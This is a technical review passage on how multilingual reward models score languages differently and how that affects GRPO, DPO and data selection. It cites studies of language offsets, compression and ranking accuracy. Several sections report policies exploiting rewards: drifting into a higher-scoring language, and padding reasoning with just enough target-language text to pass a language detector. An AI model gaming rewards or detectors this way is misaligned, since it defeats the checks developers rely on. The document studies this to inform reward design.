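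TRank is a readability scorer, not a preference reward model. Ichihara and colleagues also did not compare its scores for the same text in several languages, so an offset is a likely but unproven explanation. The experiment still shows that GRPO can lead a model to abandon the language it was told to use when text in another language scores higher.

Most other reports of language switching concern models trained to reason through mathematical problems and rewarded for correct answers. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes GRPO training of three small models on school mathematics problems translated into five languages. When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained on the Ukrainian version, the share of Ukrainian words in its reasoning fell from 83% to 0.3%, while its accuracy rose from 54% to 71%. A program checked the final number, so there was no reward model and no offset.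 The model solved more problems when it reasoned in English, so training reinforced reasoning in English.

How far a model drifted depended on the language, the difficulty of the problems, and how words were sampled during training. The same Llama model stayed almost entirely in Chinese and Japanese. Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct used 94% Korean words after training on the easier Korean problems, but only 14.5% when the training set also included harder ones. Excluding the least likely words from sampling during training kept the Llama model's share of Ukrainian words at about 82%, but its accuracy then reached only 64%. This is consistent with the point that a policy must produce the other language by chance before training can reinforce it.

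*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning model, describes preliminary runs in which outputs often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. *LANG* (2026) finds that training without an explicit language constraint makes models more accurate but less consistent in their language. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that in bilingual reasoning, models switch from Chinese to English far more often than the reverse, and mix languages more on harder problems.

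None of this is good evidence for the reward-model incentive, and the direction of the drift counts against that explanation. The reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested tend to score English lowest, so their offsets would push a policy away from English, but reasoning models mostly drift towards it. If both effects occurred in one model, they could partly hide each other.

Preference tuning can also disturb a model's choice of language when no offset is involved. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) found many more stray foreign words in a model's replies after tuning on English instructions and then English preferences. Since the preference data were in English, a score difference between languages can't have been the cause. The paper hypothesises that preference learning itself may encourage such confusion.

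The claim that a policy would switch languages to exploit a preference reward model's offset is therefore still a prediction, but a plausible one, because policies trained with GRPO have exploited language differences in two other kinds of reward.

### Penalties for the wrong language

Developers can counter the incentive by lowering the reward for answers in the wrong language. When Ichihara and colleagues gave non-Chinese outputs a very bad readability score, the share of such outputs after GRPO training fell from 68.7% to 1.2%, below the untuned model's 14.7%. The model's win rate against its untuned version rose to 71.5%.

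The penalty has to match the scale of the reward. *Think Natively* (2025) subtracts 1 when the reasoning or the answer is not in the language of the input, and *Magistral* adds 0.1 when everything is in the same language. Both combine these terms with rewards for correct answers. A reward model's offset can be much larger than these terms. In the Hindi example with β = 1, subtracting 1 would reduce the optimal Hindi share from 32% to about 15%, and returning it to 1% would take a penalty of 3.8.

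A very large penalty distorts GRPO in a different way. If the developer gives a Hindi answer a score of −20 and groups it with the three English answers, the English advantages become 0.93, 0.53 and 0.23. Even the worst English answer now has a positive advantage, and the gap between the best and worst English answers is less than a third of what it was. The distortion fades as wrong-language answers become rare, but early in training the model learns mostly to avoid Hindi and little about quality.

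The way the language term enters the reward also matters. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) describes CURE-Med, a system for medical reasoning in 13 languages whose reward is a weighted sum of correctness (0.65), language consistency (0.30) and format (0.05). A wrong answer in the right language and format therefore still earns 0.35. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) measured the effect in a similar set-up, where C is 1 for a correct answer and ℓ measures use of the right language. Wrong answers received 63.1% of all positive reward under the sum 0.7C + 0.3ℓ, and none under the product C(0.7 + 0.3ℓ). Accuracy on competition mathematics was 5.0% in the first phase, which used the sum, and 17.2% in the second, which used the product. However, the second phase continued from the first, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

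*R3S* (2026) is stricter about language. It assigns a reward of 0 to a correct answer in the wrong language and 0.1 to a wrong answer in the right language.

Products of this kind don't carry over directly to reward models, because their scores have no natural zero. Halving the score of every wrong-language answer would lower a score of 4 to 2 but raise a score of −4 to −2. The rule would then punish or reward the switch depending on the offset it was supposed to neutralise. Subtracting a constant from the scores of wrong-language answers, or giving them all the same low score, avoids this.

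All these penalties rely on a language detector. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports that the *Think Natively* method, combined with a reward from a stronger judge model, often produced reasoning that was supposed to be in the target language but was full of Chinese and English words. The paper attributes this to the policy having learned to include just enough of the target language to pass the detector. The prompt's language is also sometimes the wrong target, as in any translation task. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) therefore rewards using the question's language unless the prompt explicitly asks for another.

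In the Ukrainian experiment, a reward for language consistency kept the reasoning in Ukrainian but noticeably reduced the gain in accuracy. *Magistral* reports no such loss. Some loss is unsurprising when the model really reasons better in English, because the constraint then stops it from doing so. But if a language scores higher only because of an offset, ruling it out doesn't reduce quality.

### Statistics pooled over prompts

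Even if every answer is in the language of its prompt, offsets can return when training processes different prompts together. Suppose the developer puts the three English answers and the three Hindi ones in one batch and standardises all six scores with their common mean of 4.6 and standard deviation of 3.4. The English advantages are then 0.41, −0.75 and −1.62, and the Hindi ones are 1.51, 0.58 and −0.12, so the middling answer has a negative advantage in English but a positive one in Hindi.

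The pooled mean is the same for every answer to a prompt, so, like a wrong baseline in PPO, it can disturb training but doesn't make training favour bad Hindi answers over good ones. If the developer subtracts each prompt's own mean and then divides by the batch's standard deviation, the offset disappears, but the Hindi advantages are still only 80% as large as the English ones.

Ichihara and colleagues tried a fixed version of pooled standardisation, with means and variances estimated once from 2021 translation data. It worked about as well as their per-prompt method at preventing the model from exploiting the readability score. But they warn that in other translation data these statistics vary between domains, which makes learning unstable. Languages with different offsets and scales would pose the same problem.

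Their main theorem also qualifies the result that GRPO removes scale differences by dividing by the standard deviation. That result assumes that the reward model's score is the only reward. Developers often add others, such as a language penalty or a bonus for keeping to a length, and plain GRPO standardises the sum. For uncorrelated rewards and large groups, Ichihara and colleagues show that the correlation between one reward and the resulting advantage is

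$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma}$$

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that reward and σ that of the sum. A reward model with compressed Hindi scores therefore has less influence in Hindi. In the example, the scores have a standard deviation of 2.87 in English and 2.29 in Hindi. If the developer adds an unrelated reward with a standard deviation of 2, the correlation with the reward model's score is 0.82 in English but 0.75 in Hindi. The MO-GRPO method standardises each reward separately within the prompt before adding them up, so both the offset and the scale of every reward cancel again.

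Pooled selection does more damage than pooled standardisation because it changes the training data. Suppose a developer wants to fine-tune on the best two of the six answers. The correct choice is the best answer in each language, but the two highest scores, 9.8 and 6.6, both belong to Hindi answers. Pooled selection therefore drops the best English answer, and the average quality of the selected answers falls from 6 to 4 on the English scale.

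Zhou and colleagues give a real example from a safety test with the prompt "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" One of their reward models, Skywork-LLaMA-8B, correctly ranks an answer that challenges the premise above one that accepts it, in both English and Ukrainian. But the worse answer scores −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so it fails their common cut-off in English and passes it in Ukrainian. Over the whole safety test, 23% of English answers and 67% of Ukrainian ones pass the cut-off.

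A separate cut-off for each language would fix this, provided the developer can tell which language a text is in. Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi safety prompts in English text, and a standard language detector classified 44% of them as English. The lower English cut-off then applied to these items, and overall acceptance rose from 50% to 75%.

Selecting pairs by the size of their score gap favours English instead, because the Hindi gaps are compressed. A developer who first selects answers by score and then selects pairs by gap would favour Hindi in the first step and English in the second. Selecting a fixed number of pairs per prompt by rank avoids both biases.

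### Wrong labels

Labelled DPO is immune to offsets, scale and monotone distortion, but it has no protection against a wrong ranking. Suppose that the reward model labels a certain kind of pair wrongly with probability ε. Let Δ be the implicit reward gap in favour of the truly better answer. The average DPO loss is

$$L(\Delta) = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

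and its derivative is σ(Δ) − (1 − ε). Setting this to zero gives the gap at which the loss is lowest:

$$\Delta^* = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

Beyond this gap, the occasional wrong labels raise the average loss more than the correct ones lower it. At the start of training, when Δ is zero, the average push towards the better answer is 1 − 2ε times as strong as with perfect labels. The third column below gives the best gap as a difference in log-ratios at β = 0.1, the value Zhang and colleagues used.

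| Correct labels | Best implicit gap | Difference in log-ratios at β = 0.1 | Initial push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | No limit | No limit | 100% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 22 | 80% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 11 | 50% |
| 56% | 0.24 | 2.4 | 12% |
| 20% | −1.39 | −14 | −60% |

Real training often stops long before it reaches the best gap, so the last column may better indicate what a short run achieves. At 56% accuracy, the push is still in the right direction but is weak relative to the random variation between pairs, so a developer would need many more pairs to get the same benefit.

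The formula treats errors as random, yet a reward model is deterministic and gives a pair the same wrong label every time. "Random" here has to mean that the errors follow no pattern the language model could learn, so that they largely cancel over many different pairs. Otherwise, the language model learns the pattern. Suppose a reward model is right about 75% of Hindi pairs. It might be right 75% of the time on every kind of pair, in which case tuning is weaker but improves answers of every kind. Or it might always be wrong on the quarter of pairs where the worse answer contains a confident factual error, and always right on the rest. Tuning would then work at full strength on most answers while teaching the language model to make confident factual errors. More data would help in the first case but make the problem worse in the second.

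The relevant accuracy is also the accuracy on the pairs used for tuning, which can differ greatly from benchmark accuracy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained several English reward models, using a stronger reward model in place of human judgment. One, trained only on a standard collection of answers by other language models, correctly ranked 76.2% of pairs from that collection but only 58.7% of pairs written by the model they wanted to tune. In the formula, that drop reduces the best gap from 1.16 to 0.35.

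Pairing answers whose scores are far apart has the opposite effect. Suppose that quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed, with equal variance, across a model's answers to a prompt. The reward model then ranks 75% of randomly chosen pairs correctly. If the developer instead scores 64 answers and, as Zhang and colleagues do, pairs the highest-scoring one with the one whose score is closest to two standard deviations below the mean, over 99% of the labels are correct. A mediocre reward model can therefore produce very accurate labels if the developer has enough answers to choose from.

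Clean labels don't remove systematic errors, though. In this set-up, on average half of the score gap between the two selected answers comes from quality and half from error. Error scattered over many unrelated details does little harm, but if it comes mainly from one feature, such as length or a flattering tone, the chosen answer will usually have more of that feature, and DPO will train the model to produce it along with quality. The language-by-item interaction in a reward model's scores is therefore more worrying when it has a consistent cause.

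### Scores that barely differ

Ranking every answer correctly is still not always enough. Razin and colleagues study the variance of a reward model's scores over a policy's own answers to a prompt. If the policy's likely answers all get nearly the same score, the average reward hardly changes when the policy shifts probability from one to another, so the gradient is close to zero. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

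$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\,R(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

This holds for both the true reward and the reward model's score. A small initial gradient could still grow quickly, so the proof also shows that the higher derivatives are small, which prevents this. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each answer, Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow. They also prove that training can be fast with a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly, if it scores one good answer much higher than the rest.

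The experiments used RLOO to tune Pythia-2.8B, a small English language model. The researchers made one perfectly accurate reward model by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order, which gave it a variance of 0.11. Five ordinary reward models had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 and ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own pairs correctly. The perfectly accurate model raised the true reward markedly more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training on one imperfect reward model even worked better than training on the true reward itself. With longer training this advantage can disappear, because the policy starts to exploit the imperfect model's errors. The comparison involves only a handful of reward models and one deliberately extreme case, so it establishes that the effect is real but not how often it matters.

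The theory covers policy gradient methods such as PPO, RLOO and GRPO. Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't extend to best-of-n selection, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. They leave open whether it applies to other methods. Labelled DPO doesn't use the distance between scores, so compressing them doesn't slow training as long as the labels stay the same. Low variance can still harm training indirectly if the scores are so close that small errors determine their order.

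For reinforcement learning in several languages, a uniformly compressed scale is the milder form of the problem. Multiplying all Hindi scores by 0.8 multiplies their variance by 0.64, which raises the lower bound on training time by about 16% if all the prompts are in Hindi. A developer could undo this exactly by multiplying β by 0.8 and dividing the learning rate by 0.8. Razin and colleagues had put all reward models on a common scale before their experiments, so compression did not cause the slower training they observed. The reward models differed in how they spaced scores within that scale, and no single constant per language can correct uneven spacing. GRPO adapts to each prompt by dividing by the standard deviation, but this magnifies noise along with real differences.

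Variance also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that different reward models can be better for training different policies, even when the policies start with the same average quality. A reward model that clearly separates the Hindi answers in a benchmark may therefore give almost identical scores to everything a particular language model writes in Hindi.

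## Measurements of score levels across languages

Researchers can measure how far a reward model departs from cross-language calibration by comparing its scores for the same answer in many languages. Zhou and colleagues did this with 400 items in 23 languages, taken from RewardBench and its translated version, M-RewardBench. The items fall into four categories: Chat; Chat-Hard, which has prompts designed to mislead an evaluator; Reasoning, which covers mathematics and code; and Safety.

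Four reward models scored each answer together with its prompt, which was in the same language. Two are Skywork models from an older generation than the one in CROCO. Four prompted judges, which are language models given written instructions, rated the same material from 1 to 5.

### Size and direction of the shifts

The judges' average marks ranged from 3.20 in Italian to 3.71 in Hindi, with English near the bottom at 3.25. The reward models scored Greek highest, followed by Hebrew, Arabic and Hindi, and scored English lowest. Languages with less text on the web generally got higher scores. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, was −0.81. This may be surprising, since language models usually perform worse in languages with less training text.

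Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on Safety and Chat-Hard with two more judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. Both tended to give higher marks to languages with less web text, with rank correlations between −0.58 and −0.73. Their average marks differed between languages by 0.55 to 1.28 points.

"Lower-resource" is relative here. The researchers classify 17 of the 23 languages, including Hindi, Arabic and Persian, as high-resource and the other six as medium-resource. The reward models gave Indonesian, one of those six, one of the lowest average scores. The test does not cover languages such as Yoruba or Amharic, where reward models have had far less text to learn from.

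The size of the shift is harder to assess for reward models than for judges, because each reward model has its own scale. Zhou and colleagues standardised the scores and describe the languages as differing by about ±0.5 on a ±1 scale. But for one reward model, URM-LLaMA, the squares of the 92 published averages (23 languages in four categories) add up to 91, as they would if the averages themselves had been standardised. The ±0.5 is therefore not measured against the spread of individual answers' scores. The share of the variance in scores that language explains is a better guide. It ranges from 0.7% to 16.5% across the 16 combinations of reward model and category, and averages 4.4%.

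Even a modest shift in scores can greatly change how many responses pass a cut-off. Zhou and colleagues set a single cut-off at the median score for each reward model and category, then compared acceptance rates between languages. The gap between the most and least accepted language, averaged over the four reward models, was 43.0 percentage points in Chat-Hard, 36.9 in Safety, 33.8 in Chat and 20.1 in Reasoning. The gap can be larger for a single reward model, such as the 44 points between English and Ukrainian in the earlier Skywork-LLaMA example.

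The pattern of offsets differs between reward models. The language averages of URM-LLaMA and Skywork-LLaMA, which have the same underlying language model, correlated at 0.59, but the correlation for some other pairs of evaluators was close to zero. In CROCO, Zhang and colleagues found similar average scores in every language with the newer Skywork model they used. A developer therefore can't measure the offsets of one reward model and apply them to another.

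### Uncertainty as an explanation

Zhou and colleagues suspected that reward models are more lenient when they are less sure. They measured uncertainty by how improbable the underlying language model finds an answer, adding up the surprise at each of its T tokens:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} \log P(t_j \mid t_{<j}, x)$$

When scores were averaged over all the reward models, languages with a higher negative log-likelihood had higher scores (rank correlation 0.81). For individual models the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.67, and in Reasoning it was negative for two of them.

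This measure is hard to separate from length in tokens. For URM-LLaMA, the average NLL is 3,603 in English and 9,441 in Hebrew, yet the average per token is almost the same, at 33.5 and 34.0. Hebrew appears more uncertain because the same content takes about 2.6 times as many tokens. Zhou and colleagues defend the sum, arguing that dividing by the number of tokens hides the difficulty of languages that a tokenizer cuts into many pieces. That is a fair argument, but a reward model that favours answers with more tokens would produce the same correlation. The values per token are also implausibly high. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary would average only 11.8, so there may be an error in the calculation.

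Other measures of uncertainty don't have this problem. URM-LLaMA rates five attributes of an answer and combines them into a score. Languages in which the five ratings disagreed more had higher scores, with a correlation of 0.73. For two of the prompted judges, Zhou and colleagues sampled five judgments of each answer and measured how much the judgments varied in meaning. Languages with more variation also had higher scores, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.68. The link between uncertainty and leniency is therefore probably real at the level of whole languages.

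However, NLL does not account for the whole language effect. Zhou and colleagues predicted scores from NLL alone and then from NLL and language together. Adding language improved the prediction significantly in 15 of the 16 combinations, explaining a further 1% to 19% of the variance. They also tested whether uncertain answers score higher within each language. On Chat-Hard, BTRM-Qwen scored them higher in all 23 languages, but URM-LLaMA scored them lower in all 23. These opposite results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that uncertainty raises scores.

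### Subtracting an offset

If the shifts were pure offsets, a developer could remove them by subtraction. Zhou and colleagues estimated the offset of each language as

$$\hat b_\ell = \text{average score in language } \ell - \text{average score over all languages}$$

and subtracted it from every score in that language, separately for each reward model and category. They report that this removed 100% of the variance between language averages, and they take it as confirmation that a single number per language captures the differences. But the result is true by construction. After one subtracts each group's average, all groups have an average of zero, however distorted the scores within them may be.

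The effect on acceptance rates is more informative. Subtracting the offsets reduced the average gap between the most and least accepted language from 33.4 to 11.6 percentage points, and from 43.0 to 13.0 in Chat-Hard. These figures may be optimistic, because the researchers estimated the offsets on the same answers they tested, separately for each category. A single offset per language would probably work less well on new answers of mixed types. Subtracting an offset is equivalent to using a separate cut-off for each language, so it also fails when the language detector misidentifies a language.

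The spread of scores still differs between languages after the subtraction. The standard deviation around the language average is 5.92 in English but only 4.69 in Persian and 4.70 in Hindi. The Hindi spread is 79% of the English one, close to the scale of 0.8 in the running example. This difference hardly affects acceptance rates when the cut-off is at the median, but it does when the cut-off is stricter. If scores follow a normal distribution, a cut-off 5.92 points above each language's average accepts 16% of English answers and 10% of Persian ones.

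Zhou and colleagues also split the variance of the corrected scores into two parts. On average, 81.2% reflects differences between answers that are consistent across languages. The remaining 18.8% is language-by-item interaction, which ranges from 10.8% for BTRM-Qwen to 25.3% for Skywork-Gemma. Differences between languages in the spread of scores also count as interaction, but they account for less than one percentage point of it, so nearly all of the interaction is specific to particular answers.

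Interaction of this size could alone explain most of the remaining gap in acceptance rates. If scores are normally distributed and errors are independent across answers, it would produce a gap of about 10 points between the highest and lowest of 23 rates, with 100 answers per language. The remaining gap of 11.6 points is therefore weak evidence of any further systematic difference between languages.

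Zhou and colleagues conclude that the offset is the dominant part of the problem. This is correct for acceptance rates, because errors on individual answers largely average out and an offset doesn't. For individual scores, however, the interaction is larger than the offset. Offsets account for 4.4% of the total variance on average, while the interaction accounts for about 18%. The hypothesis of Zhang and colleagues requires errors that are mostly offsets and mild changes of scale, but the errors in these data mostly take other forms.

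That does not mean 18% of preference labels would be wrong. If a reward model scores every Hindi answer about tax law too high, the error counts as interaction but cancels when the model compares two Hindi answers to the same question. Uneven translation quality also adds to the interaction, even if the reward model makes no errors. If scores are roughly normal, those in two languages would rank two randomly chosen answers from this test in the same order about 80% of the time. But both answers would be bad and would belong to different prompts, so the figure is weak evidence about pairs with one good and one bad answer to the same prompt.

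### Offset or compression

Zhou and colleagues measured score levels only on rejected answers, as they note in an appendix. They chose rejected answers because the scores vary more, which makes differences between languages easier to detect. It is therefore unclear whether lower-resource languages get higher scores in general or only for rejected answers.

Suppose an English reward model gives good answers an average score of 4 and bad ones −4, but halves all scores in another language, to 2 and −2. A researcher who looked only at the bad answers would find an offset of +2, although the good answers lost two points and the average over all answers did not change.

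In general, let m_c and m_r be the average English scores of chosen and rejected answers, and let another language have scale a and offset b relative to English. The two averages then change by

$$\delta_c = b - (1-a)\,m_c, \qquad \delta_r = b - (1-a)\,m_r$$

and the difference between the changes is

$$\delta_r - \delta_c = (1-a)(m_c - m_r)$$

A pure offset raises the average scores of chosen and rejected answers by the same amount, whereas compression raises the rejected average more and may lower the chosen one. Publishing the average scores of the chosen answers by language would therefore be enough to distinguish the two cases. Zhou and colleagues must already have these scores, because they report how often each reward model prefers the chosen answer.

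The published averages give some support to the inference that compression explains part of the shift. The table shows the standardised scores of rejected answers, averaged over the four reward models, with the other 22 languages combined.

| Category | English | Other languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| Reasoning | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Chat-Hard | −0.82 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
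| Safety | −2.15 | −1.38 | 0.77 |

The difference is roughly three to four times as large in the two categories where English answers score lowest. This is what one would expect if scores outside English were compressed toward the middle, whereas a constant offset would give about the same difference in every category. Skywork-Gemma shows the pattern most clearly. It scores English above the average of the other languages in Chat and Reasoning but below it in Chat-Hard and Safety, which a constant offset can't explain. Skywork-LLaMA scores English well below the others in all four categories, which suggests that its non-English scores are shifted upward as well as compressed. The narrower spread of scores in Persian and Hindi also fits compression, since random errors alone would widen the spread. However, there are only four categories, and they differ in much besides their average score.

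Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *MM-Eval*, had earlier scored both good and bad answers. They used Belebele, a set of reading comprehension questions that people had translated into 122 languages. The prompt asked for an example of a reading comprehension test. The chosen answer was a real test, and the rejected answer combined a passage, a question and answer choices from different tests, so it made no sense. They compared the average scores of the two kinds of answer, using 50 items per language.

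For all three evaluators with plotted averages, the gap between the average scores of good and bad answers tended to be smaller in languages with fewer resources. Bad answers scored higher than in English, and good ones scored lower. One of the three evaluators was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which Zhou and colleagues also tested. This is direct evidence that the average scores are compressed, but it comes from one rather artificial kind of text and includes languages much less common than those in the later study.

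Son and colleagues summarise the effect in a Language Consistency Index. For each language, they divide the average gap between chosen and rejected answers by the largest such gap in any language, and then average the ratios. Proprietary judges scored about 0.8 or more, while open judges and reward models rarely exceeded 0.6. The index measures only gaps, so an offset doesn't affect it.

A smaller average gap can arise in two ways, which have very different consequences for preference tuning. The evaluator may shrink every gap a little, which leaves the order intact, or it may get some pairs badly wrong. Son and colleagues read the explanations written by one open judge, Prometheus2-8x7B, and found badly wrong scores. It gave a coherent test 5 points in English and 1 in Malayalam, where it claimed that the question was unrelated to the passage. It gave an incoherent test 1 point in English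 and 5 in Amharic. Such errors are harder to find in a reward model, which doesn't write explanations, but they could equally produce averages that look as if every gap had shrunk slightly.

Compression would also change the prediction about language switching. The earlier calculation assumed that every Hindi answer gets a higher score, whatever its quality. If only bad answers get higher scores, a policy that already writes good English answers would gain no reward by switching to Hindi and may lose some. The danger for safety filters remains because they depend on how high bad answers score.

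### Changing only the answer's language

Zhou and colleagues don't test answers in a different language from the prompt, which is the case that matters for language switching. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing this case with CARB, a benchmark of how well reward models judge culturally specific answers in ten languages.

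For their consistency test, they drew 100 items per language from the questions on cultural common knowledge. They translated the answers into all ten languages but left each prompt in its original language. They then compared the score of each translation with the score of the answer in the prompt's own language, converting the difference Δ into a consistency value:

$$e^{-k|\Delta|}$$

Identical scores give a value of 1, and k determines how quickly the value falls as the scores move apart. A reward model with a wider range of scores will look less consistent unless the models are first put on a common scale.

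Consistency varied considerably between reward models and between prompt languages. Models that did better on the benchmark overall were also more consistent. The best one gave fairly similar scores across languages when the prompt was in Chinese, while the next two gave higher scores to English. Zhou and colleagues found a difference in the opposite direction, but the two results don't contradict each other, because an English answer to an Arabic prompt is a different case from an English answer to an English prompt. If a reward model gives higher scores to English answers when the prompt is in another language, reinforcement learning would reward a shift towards English. But the formula uses the absolute value of each difference, which removes its direction, so a developer can't tell from the consistency values how strong that incentive is.

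A related experiment compared the effects of language and content on scores. The CARB researchers took 100 items from each of the Arabic, Chinese and Spanish parts of the benchmark. They either altered the central cultural fact in the answer or made a superficial change, such as rephrasing the answer, removing the name of the culture or translating the answer into another language. The top reward model's score moved most when the fact changed, while the weaker models' scores moved more in response to the superficial changes. Such a weaker model could prefer a false answer in one language to a true answer in another.

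### Prompted judges and good answers

Several studies of prompted judges use correct or reference answers, which complement the rejected answers in Zhou and colleagues' test. If judges use a narrower range of marks in weaker languages, they should give good answers lower marks in those languages than in English.

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five judges parallel correct answers from five tasks in 25 languages. They treated each language as a separate rater and calculated Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. They report an average of about 0.3, but the values in their main table average 0.24 for correct-or-incorrect verdicts and 0.17 for scores from 1 to 5. Agreement was especially poor in low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved it.

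Kappa exaggerates the inconsistency when nearly all the verdicts are the same. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the correct answers in a reading comprehension task, so on average its verdicts in two languages must have agreed at least 95% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.14. Kappa also doesn't show which languages get higher scores, so we can't use it to confirm or refute compression.

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) does report whether English or the low-resource languages scored higher, and the result depended on the prompt. The study collected more than a million marks from four judges in 27 languages, mostly for human-written reference answers, using nine prompting strategies. With one prompt that combined English instructions with answers in the target language, the low-resource languages were 0.13 points ahead on average. When the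 judge had to reason step by step before giving a mark, English was 0.21 points ahead. This pattern does not fit uniform compression, but the test was not very sensitive. Average marks were above 4.5 out of 5 in question answering and in translation with reference answers, so good answers in English had little room to score higher than the rest.

The judges in Zhou and colleagues' study received their instructions in the language of each answer, so some of the half-point range between languages could come from the translated instructions. When Mehrabi and colleagues switched from English instructions to instructions in the answer's language, the average mark from Gemma 3 rose by 0.83 and the average from Aya Expanse fell by 0.32, although the answers were the same. For Yoruba, the average from Aya Expanse fell by 2.16. The reward models received no instructions, so translation of the instructions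 can't explain the shifts in their scores.

### Translation as a possible cause

Nearly all these tests assume that a translated answer is as good as the original. Zhou and colleagues say professional human translators translated M-RewardBench, whereas Son and colleagues and the CARB researchers call it machine-translated. Clumsy translation should normally lower a score, so at first sight it can't explain why languages other than English scored higher.

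A preference for the style of translated text could explain why Zhou and colleagues found that reward models score English lowest and lower-resource languages highest. In M-RewardBench, the English answers are originals and all the others are translations. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports that GPT-4o favours translated text, and that this bias is minimal in high-resource languages but much stronger in low-resource ones. A reward model with the same bias would produce the pattern Zhou and colleagues found even if it had no offset for answers originally written in lower-resource languages. Nobody has yet reported whether the reward models they tested share GPT-4o's bias.

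The same difficulty arises when calibrating other kinds of reward across languages. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) rewards an answer for being similar in meaning to a reference answer, which may be in another language. Similarity scores for equivalent texts varied between language pairs, so the method corrects them using statistics collected before training from 30 translated pairs per language combination and from mismatched answers. Using both matching and mismatched pairs gives information about the scale of the scores as well as their offset. However, the matching pairs are machine translations, so the correction may not fit text that a policy writes directly in the target language.

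A developer could test for the effect of translation by translating English answers into Hindi and back. If the reward model scores the back-translated English higher than the original, part of the apparent language offset comes from the model's tendency to score translated prose higher. The developer could then measure the remaining offset using answers written directly in Hindi and rated for quality by Hindi speakers.

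## Measurements of ranking accuracy within each language

Offsets and changes of scale that apply to a whole language don't affect the order of answers within it. If a reward model ranks fewer pairs correctly in Hebrew translation than in the English original, it must therefore be making errors on particular answers, unless the translation is at fault. This makes pairwise accuracy by language a fairly direct test of the assumption that reward models' errors outside English are mostly harmless to preference tuning.

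### A benchmark made by translation

Most of the measurements use M-RewardBench, which has 2,869 preference pairs in each language: 1,430 in Reasoning, 736 in Safety, 407 in Chat-Hard and 296 in Chat. Gureja and colleagues translated the pairs with Google Translate, although Zhou and colleagues wrongly credit professional translators. Human reviewers then removed prompts that had several translation errors or that make little sense outside English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon".

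Each translated pair starts with the label of its English original. To check these labels, Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to pick the better answer in a sample of pairs. The speakers agreed with the existing label in 80% to 87% of cases before the researchers cleaned up the data, and in 94% to 98% afterwards. Most disagreements came from Safety pairs in which the speaker preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The researchers discussed these cases with the speakers and updated labels to match what the category tests, so the later figures are not an independent check. A native speaker without such guidance might score little better than 90% on this benchmark.

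### English and other languages in 2024

Gureja and colleagues tested about two dozen models of three kinds. Prompted judges, which read both answers and name the better one, were on average 3 points less accurate outside English. The drop was more than 8 points for ordinary reward models and for language models tuned with DPO, whose implicit rewards served as scores. In the worst cases it exceeded 13 points.

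Among the ten best models, average accuracy fell by about 6 points in Chat, Chat-Hard and Safety but only about 2 in Reasoning, where much of the material stays the same in translation. Losses in Chat varied widely between models. Seven prompted judges lost less than 3 points each, while the reward models URM-LLaMA and BTRM-Qwen lost 21 and 10 points, and Tülu 2 13B DPO lost 20.

Accuracy also varied between the other languages. Averaged over all the models in the full results, it ranged from 64% in Persian to 70% in Portuguese. The range was much wider for some models. Tülu 2.5 13B, a reward model, ranked 75% of Portuguese pairs correctly but only 56% of Hindi ones, whereas GPT-4 Turbo, a prompted judge, stayed between 82% and 85% in every language.

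A reward model can be equally accurate in two languages and still prefer different responses in each. If it ranks 80% of pairs correctly in both English and Turkish, its mistakes could fall on the same pairs in both languages, or on different pairs, in which case its preference could differ on up to 40% of them. Gureja and colleagues therefore compared each model's preferences on the English pairs with its preferences on the translated pairs, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. No model was fully consistent. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate than Llama 3 70B, but its preferences changed between languages more often. Most of the changes were in the Chat category, where quality is partly a matter of taste.

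### Averages for current models

Those scores are now largely out of date. The best model of 2024, the proprietary judge GPT-4 Turbo, averaged 83.5% on M-RewardBench. Zhang and colleagues report 88.2% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the open 8-billion-parameter reward model they used for tuning, and 90.8% for the prompted judge Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

The gap to English has narrowed too, at least for prompted judges. *mR3* reports results for several recent judges, and the strongest are less than 3 points below their scores on the English RewardBench. The comparison is approximate because the two benchmarks don't contain exactly the same pairs.

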